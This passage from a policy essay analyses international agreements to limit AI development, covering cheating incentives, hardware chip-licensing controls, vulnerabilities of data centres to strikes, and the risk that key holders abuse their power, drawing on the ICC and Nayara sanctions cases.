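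The value of winning is the weaker of the two assumptions, because nobody knows how highly a government would value it. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, any value above about 2.2 makes cheating worthwhile, even if the rival detects it immediately and the cheater gains no head start. Faster detection cannot deter a government that values winning this highly. Such a government would keep to the agreement only if it saw a greater danger in racing or gained more from the agreement.

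Cheating isn't worthwhile, whatever a state's chance of winning, if P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), where U(W) is the value the state places on winning. Aarne and Petrie mistakenly print this threshold as 1/U(W), which is correct only when U(W) is 2. For a state that values winning at 4, the correct threshold is 75%, but the printed formula gives 25%. The error makes cooperation with the most ambitious states look much easier than it is.

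The same test applies to joining. Aarne and Petrie argue that a leading state with an 80% chance of winning might still sign. With the numbers in their main example, it would narrowly refuse, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08. It would sign if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the weaker state offered concessions that raised the agreement's value above 1.08.

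### What the model leaves out

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, although the model gives both outcomes the same value. If losing to a human rival were worth 0.3, the limit in the main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. They also note that a state with a large lead could use some of it to work on safety, so in reality no level of danger makes cheating completely pointless.

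The model also treats every discovered violation as the end of the agreement. Real violations range from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre, and the parties might recover from the smaller ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the violator could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections. But finding one secret data centre would make everyone wonder whether there were others. The model leaves out false alarms, hostages, and any third state that could overtake both powers while they cooperate.

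Friedman's objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but not why the state should keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change.

A newer model, from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), includes one such change. In it, two states pause development of stronger AI but keep adding chips, and the weaker state starts six months behind. If the weaker state secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it waited a year, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more chips. A monitoring system that took ten months to discover the cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

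As this time shrinks, the two states need more monitoring to deter cheating, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's main example, that happens after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

These dates depend on assumed values, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides some of the most important ones. The model also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive, although in the same example the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after the pause. The general point that the parties may have to respond faster each year a pause lasts is more convincing than the dates. Limiting the number of chips as well as their use would make the time available to respond shrink more slowly.

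### Evidence alone or binding rules

When an agreement relies on evidence alone, every party can leave quickly and still have working chips. Aarne and Petrie expect this to keep the first mover's advantage small, since the others can respond as soon as they detect cheating.

The drawback is that the agreement could collapse very suddenly, because the parties would have large stocks of unrestricted chips that they could immediately use for forbidden work. Forethought calls such a stock "dry tinder". If a chip shortage would otherwise have kept AI progress gradual, chips stockpiled during a pause could cause a much faster acceleration when the pause ended.

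In Aarne and Petrie's model, a more dangerous race makes the agreement more stable because the states have more reason to avoid a race. This is a reasonable point about incentives, but an agreement can also end through accident or misjudgement, and the same unrestricted chips would then make the outcome worse.

Binding rules give some protection if an agreement suddenly collapses, because the chips continue to block forbidden work. But one side could secretly escape the rules while the other stays bound. Suppose a state finds a firmware flaw that lifts the limit on all its chips overnight, and its rival discovers the forbidden training run a month later. The rival's chips still enforce the limit, and any state with a veto over rule changes can block its removal.

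The cheat's chance of winning could then be well above 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think an escape that required altering chips by hand would be slow and limited in scale, but they find it hard to rule out a software flaw that worked on many devices at once.

Locks with a fixed term would limit the damage. If each state locked its own chips for three months at a time, the rival could use its chips again within three months of discovering the escape. In Gan's example, two years into the pause, discovery and release must take less than 5.7 months in total, so the rival would have at most 2.7 months to notice. Shorter terms would give it more time to notice, but they would also let every state use its chips sooner if the agreement failed for some other reason.

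For now, the danger of a one-sided escape seems to matter more. No AI chip has yet been shown to resist a state that controls the building, and honest states are worse off under a rule that only they obey than under no rule.

### Chips declared missing

A state that wants to cheat can also report some of its chips as lost. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 15,000 untraced in every million.

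That is plenty for a banned training run. The 16-chip limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is based on the assumption that 16 chips would need about two years to complete one. If 15,000 such chips could work together efficiently, they would need about 19 hours for the same run. A cluster that size would be fairly easy to find, so a party that cheated would probably split it into smaller sites and accept slower training.

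Withholding operating licences would stop the missing chips only until somebody found a way around the licence check. A state's engineers could also practise on the missing chips where no inspector could watch. A hundred chips would be of little use for a large training run, but they would be enough to look for a flaw, and an exploit for that flaw might then work on every chip the state had declared.

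Under the same draft, broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. The same rule could apply to missing chips, but it would be harder to apply after a war. A state could claim that chips had burned in an air raid, and inspectors might have to identify them from the wreckage.

### Drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Data centres are already wartime targets. In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from firefighting.

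Six months later, on 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates (Arab News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*, 2026). Customers could not recover data they had stored only in the lost Emirati zone. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

The strikes also made the Gulf look less attractive for AI. OpenAI had not signed its lease at the large Abu Dhabi campus by mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), though the strikes may not be the reason. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the Emirates were considering underground data centres.

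Iran said it chose these buildings because of who ran them. A third state with a grievance against the operator could therefore attack a site even in a country that both Washington and Beijing consider neutral. An operator with no military customers would be safer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities so that inspectors don't learn military secrets. This would also make the data centres less likely targets.

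A similar strike on a site full of tamper-responsive hardware could do more damage than the explosion, because the shock or the loss of power might cause undamaged machines to erase their keys. Firefighters would also have to go in, so both sides would have to inspect all the equipment again. Any backup site should be in another region, since the drones damaged two AWS data centres in the Emirates alone, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

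Some vulnerability may be useful, however. If states hid only their finished military models in containers, as Harack and colleagues suggest, a state that began to leave the agreement would risk an attack on its development sites but would probably keep some of its military AI, so its rival would have less to gain from striking first.

Sites that do the checking need protection from attack, because both sides lose if somebody destroys them. The parties would want a host far from likely wars that can defend its airspace, but countries with strong air defences often have powerful allies. Luxembourg, which already hosts data embassies, has NATO's protection, so China might not regard it as neutral.

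## Whether a key holder would abuse its power, and what can limit it

A key holder abuses its power when it uses it for something the other parties never agreed to. Refusing a licence to a state that has broken a limit on training is enforcement. Refusing the same licence over a fishing dispute is abuse, but the chips stop either way. Four kinds of abuse matter most, and they depend on different powers:

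| Abuse | Powers that make it possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coercing another state | Licence-issuing key, update-signing key where firmware expires, wiping or entry at a site abroad | The issuer delays renewals until the other state drops a tariff |
| Favouring one's own companies | Update-signing key, the Verifier's decryption key | The Verifier holds back a foreign company's finished model until a domestic rival has launched |
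| Spying through the checks | Update-signing key, data-encryption keys, repair | An update makes the chips report which customers use them |
| Controlling one's own citizens or firms | Licence-issuing key in the home government's hands | A ministry refuses licences to a company that funds the opposition |

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that if the local government issued operating licences that name a device, it would gain substantially more power over individual users.

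Licences could also help a spy, because some designs require an outgoing message at each renewal. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, this message contains single-use numbers and takes about 10 kilobytes. A message of that size could carry about 300 encryption keys, though it is far too small to carry a model.

Aarne and Petrie expect hardware that only verifies to add little to surveillance, since governments already find it easy. This is a fair point about a government watching its own citizens, but it's weaker for a rival state, which normally has no access to the building.

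Nobody has yet licensed AI chips this way, so the best evidence comes from cloud services, where a foreign company can also cut off customers who depend on it.

### The prosecutor's email account

On 6 February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. American companies could no longer provide him with technology, and violators risked up to 20 years in prison, according to JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider.

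In a statement dated 28 May, Microsoft (2025) denied ever suspending its services to the ICC. It said it had stayed in contact with the court from February onwards over the "disconnection of its sanctioned official". Microsoft accepted that Khan lost his account, but did not say who disconnected him.

British MPs questioned Microsoft about this on 10 February 2026, in a hearing recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). Charlie Maynard MP cited an Associated Press report that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, said the court had made the decision. Martin Wrigley MP replied that Khan had no reason to give up his own account, and that Microsoft had to follow the sanctions. "We did," Milward answered, but added that the ICC switches its own users on and off. According to Briefly's *Microsoft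 asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, Microsoft later apologised and asked the committee to correct an inaccuracy in this evidence, but maintained that the ICC made the decisions about user access.

The pressure to close the account came from Washington, regardless of who closed it. A government could likewise pressure a company that holds a licence-issuing key into using it to coerce others, even if the company didn't want to.

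Benjamin Thorne, a law lecturer at the University of Reading, told JusticeInfo that the sanctions, which by then covered eleven people, had slowed the prosecutor's office but not stopped its investigations. He thought sanctions on the whole court, which Trump was reportedly considering in September 2025, would bring it to a halt. The threat led staff to back up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop serving the court. A company unsure of the rules might also overcomply and cut off more than the law requires.

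### Nayara Energy

In the second case, the European Union imposed sanctions on 18 July 2025 on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13%. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global.

Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara, which sued in the Delhi High Court. Nayara said it had lost access to its own data despite "fully paid-up licences", according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It accused Microsoft of acting on its own interpretation of the European sanctions and argued that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension. Staff lost Outlook and Teams, and Nayara used Rediff, an Indian provider, for temporary email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm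 Turns to India's Rediff*.

The court issued a notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. Microsoft said in a statement that it was committed to its customers in India and was still in talks with the European Union about Nayara's service, but the statement included no detailed defence of the suspension (Lokmat Times, *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case*, 2025).

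According to WorldECR (2025), Nayara announced that the court had disposed of the case in its favour and left it free to return if the problem recurred. Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that the company withdrew its petition. No judge seems to have decided whether the suspension was lawful.

An American company had cut off an Indian one because of a European law. Several governments could pressure a chipmaker with customers on several continents, so a buyer would have to worry about more than the chipmaker's home government.

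The case also shows that a local court can help, but Microsoft has an Indian subsidiary that a Delhi judge can summon. A judge would have much less power over the government of a rival state if it held the key. Nayara could also find another email provider within days, but the owner of a large data centre could hardly replace its chips that fast.

Both disputes were about sanctions, so they are evidence that governments will use a provider to pressure others. They are weak evidence of how often key holders would spy or favour their own companies.

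### What changed in Europe

Microsoft had already promised in April 2025, before the story about Khan's email, to fight any government order to suspend its European cloud services, "including by pursuing litigation in court", as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says it’ll protect EU cloud customers from shutdown demands*. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026), in *One year on*, describe what the company had done by the following April:

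- The promise is legally binding in its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission.
- A board made up only of European nationals oversees its European activities.
- A partnership with Delos Cloud, a German company, is meant to keep services running in a crisis.
- Staff living in Europe approve and monitor remote access by Microsoft's engineers to systems holding customer data, and a tamper-evident ledger records it.
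- Customers can run some products, including AI models, on their own machines with no outside connection.

Some public bodies are also reducing their dependence. On 31 October 2025 the ICC confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open-source software from a company that Germany's interior ministry founded in 2022. The Dutch government, which hosts the court, has been talking to its technology suppliers to prevent overcompliance. The ICC still uses other Microsoft products, and JusticeInfo could not establish how far the replacement had progressed.

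Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm of analysts, points out that the promise to go to court helps only if the American government obeys the judges. The promise covers orders to cut customers off but not warrants for their data, as flyingpenguin's *The Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers* complains. At the British hearing, Maynard argued that "the US Government have a much bigger stick on Microsoft than anybody else".

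Disconnected machines are a better safeguard because they keep working whatever Microsoft decides. But Milward described one such product as suitable for certain kinds of work "over a period of time", and a machine becomes insecure if it goes too long without updates.

### When the customer holds the encryption keys

Another common safeguard lets the customer keep the key to its own data. The cloud service encrypts each file with a separate data key, then encrypts that data key with a master key. The master key is in a secure device that the customer controls and the provider cannot access. To open a file, the service sends the encrypted data key to this device, which decrypts it and returns it. If the device does not decrypt the key, the provider has only scrambled data, and can give only that to a government that orders it to hand over the file.

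In a weaker version, the customer creates the master key but stores it in the provider's hardware. This is more convenient, but the customer has to trust the provider's equipment and staff.

Even the stronger version has weaknesses. Most software can only work on decrypted data, so the provider's computers hold readable data while they process it. Confidential computing reduces this exposure, but it doesn't protect against an operator who physically attacks the hardware. A customer that loses its master key also loses access to its files.

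Encryption can't make a provider keep serving its customer. The provider can refuse access or delete the encrypted files, which leaves the customer with a useless key, and it can withhold security updates. Nayara would still have lost Outlook and Teams if it had held every encryption key.

Spying on an enclosure is much harder if its owner holds the data-encryption keys, but whoever issues the operating licences can still stop its chips. Limiting that power requires changing the rules that the chips follow.

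### Work that a chip will always do

Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline ruleset, which defines what a chip may do without a licence, to a bill of rights. The ruleset would prevent a total shutdown and stop anyone from banning small models everywhere.

One version allows any computation on a small enough group of chips. The designers would set the size limit at roughly what a criminal could assemble from consumer hardware anyway, since restricting smaller groups would achieve little. To keep the group small, each guarantee processor could encrypt outgoing data so that only chips on a declared list can read it. The processor would also have to limit traffic to anything not on the list, or an owner could join a thousand small groups into a large one.

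An owner could still try to train a large model in stages, carrying the half-finished model from one permitted run to the next. For training limits, Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying outside data unless an auditor has vouched for it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, a run ten times as large would take more than two years. The same delay could protect a baseline, but honest owners would face it too.

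Slowing the chips is an alternative to shutting them down. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes chips that run at full speed until someone needs to limit them, because a complete shutdown also disrupts other work on the same system. Throttling alone is a poor baseline, because a state with a million chips running at a tenth of normal speed still has the equivalent of 100,000, enough for a dangerous project. A hospital with 100 chips would have the equivalent of ten.

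The main security drawback is that nobody can force owners to repair the baseline, because signers who could replace it at will could also abolish it. A loophole in the first version might therefore last as long as the chips do. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very challenging to build into early devices, though engineers could perhaps add one later.

A baseline also protects small users better than large states. A country that rejected a new rule could continue the work the baseline permits, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major power would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. A major power would therefore still have a strong reason to give in.

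### Approvals that nobody can withdraw

An authority could also sign a particular piece of work as safe, such as running one model with its safeguards on, and chips would accept that signature permanently. A hospital could then keep using an approved model through any later dispute. Petrie and colleagues note that if authorities approved most popular models, the chips that serve users might need no licences, and only developers would have to apply.

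This would also be useful between states. Dalrymple describes a leading state sharing a model that other states run on their own hardware. Those states could use the model but not retrain it, and the leading state could not take it back. A cloud provider, by contrast, can cut off a customer's access to a model.

A model may turn out to be much more harmful than anyone realised when they approved it, and nobody could then withdraw it. A cautious authority would therefore approve few models, and slowly. Even a small improvement would need a new approval, because each approval covers only one exact model.

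A state that could grant approvals alone could exempt its own work from international rules, or approve its own companies' models months before their competitors'. Requiring several states to agree would prevent this but slow approvals.

Engineers already know how to check a signature on a fixed program, as secure boot does for firmware. Making sure that an AI chip runs only the approved model is harder. Petrie and colleagues offer the idea as a rough sketch and aren't entirely confident that every such mechanism is practical.

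### Rules that can only loosen

A ratchet lets new rules permit more than the old ones, but never less. Owners would not have to worry about a later update adding a licence requirement or making their chips report to a foreign government.

The easiest ratchet is to let owners refuse updates. This needs no special hardware, because owners would install an update only if it gave them something they wanted. Aarne and Petrie think even a ratchet built into the rules would be easier to implement than other limits on future rules. For example, a ban on rules that disadvantage particular states would require a precise technical definition of disadvantage.

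The drawback is that nobody can tighten the rules when a new danger is discovered, or make owners fix a security flaw. The first rules therefore have to be very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine such rules being introduced after a major AI accident, when governments agree that the risk is real but disagree about how large it is. The first chips might block all work above a moderate size, and go only to data centres that run approved models. Later updates would permit more kinds of work, and research would gradually move to the new chips.

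Better algorithms would slowly undermine even strict rules, because computations below the original limit could become dangerous. Computations on older chips without any controls could become dangerous too.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a way to encourage updates without forcing them, in which research chips could share advanced models only with chips that had installed a newer version. This seems workable, but it returns some power to the people who write the updates, since an owner who refused them could run only old models.

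### A licence from any one of several states

Suppose an AI chip accepts an operating licence from any one of the United States, China, the European Union or India. If Nayara had relied on such a chip, it could have ignored a European refusal and asked for an Indian licence. No single government could stop the chip, whether to coerce another state or to punish a company at home.

If any one of the four governments can license a project, the owner needs only one willing signer, so there is almost no delay. The greater drawback is weaker security, because a thief needs only one of the four keys, and any of the governments could license a project that the others considered reckless.

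It would also be harder to deal with chips that a state has reported missing. Withholding their licences reassures nobody unless all four governments can prove they haven't secretly signed one. To prove this, each government would probably need trustworthy records from every device that holds its key.

Countries without a key would gain less than the key holders. They could choose among protectors, which is better than depending on one, but each protector could still ask for something in return.

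The signature check is easy to build. Petrie and Aarne give a short program that counts valid signatures, and here it would only need to find one. The unsolved problem is how to stop the chip's owner from bypassing the check, as it is with every operating licence.

### Would controls on chips concentrate power?

Critics object that any system able to restrict the world's AI chips would dangerously concentrate power. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) warns that the American government could shut down computing clusters at home and abroad, and argues that American politicians would be outraged if foreign governments tried the same. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* adds that such controls might end up mainly protecting intellectual property for commercial reasons.

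Some supporters share the concern. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* describes control over computing power as "a double-edged sword" that could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

Aarne and Petrie reply that the realistic alternative is another form of government control. States are unlikely to adopt anything like a flexHEG agreement unless they think AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology, and if they think that, they will impose some kind of oversight anyway. The United States already restricts and monitors chip exports. Shared hardware controls could at least be more private and more open to scrutiny, and several states would have a say.

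Computing power is already concentrated. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States accounts for about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China for about 15%. Gomes argues that if most countries can reach advanced AI only through a few foreign cloud companies, they become more dependent without necessarily becoming safer. The ICC and Nayara disputes support this, since no special hardware was needed to cut off either customer's access.

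But hardware licences would make this power much stronger. Khan and Nayara both found other email providers, and the ICC can replace its office software bit by bit. A state whose chips all stopped would have few substitutes, and the issuer could target it precisely at almost no cost.

The reply is also an argument for shared control, which might not come first. Dalrymple suggests that the system could begin under one state or a few and become more multilateral through updates. The first key holders would then have to give up power voluntarily. Petrie and colleagues concede that there is little guarantee that these holders would restrict themselves, even if the technology allowed it. Critics therefore have a strong case against building the switch before negotiating who controls it. Their case against hardware that only produces evidence is much weaker, because such hardware gives nobody a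 new way to stop a chip.

Sharing keys among governments protects states from one another, but it does less for their citizens. Each government might be content to let the others grant or refuse licenses to their own populations. Aarne and Petrie suggest writing protections into national laws or constitutions and keeping enforcement off personal devices. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, similarly recommends exempting small-scale and non-AI computing. Laws help only where courts can restrain the government. Elsewhere, citizens would depend on baseline protections built into the chip itself, which early devices would probably lack.
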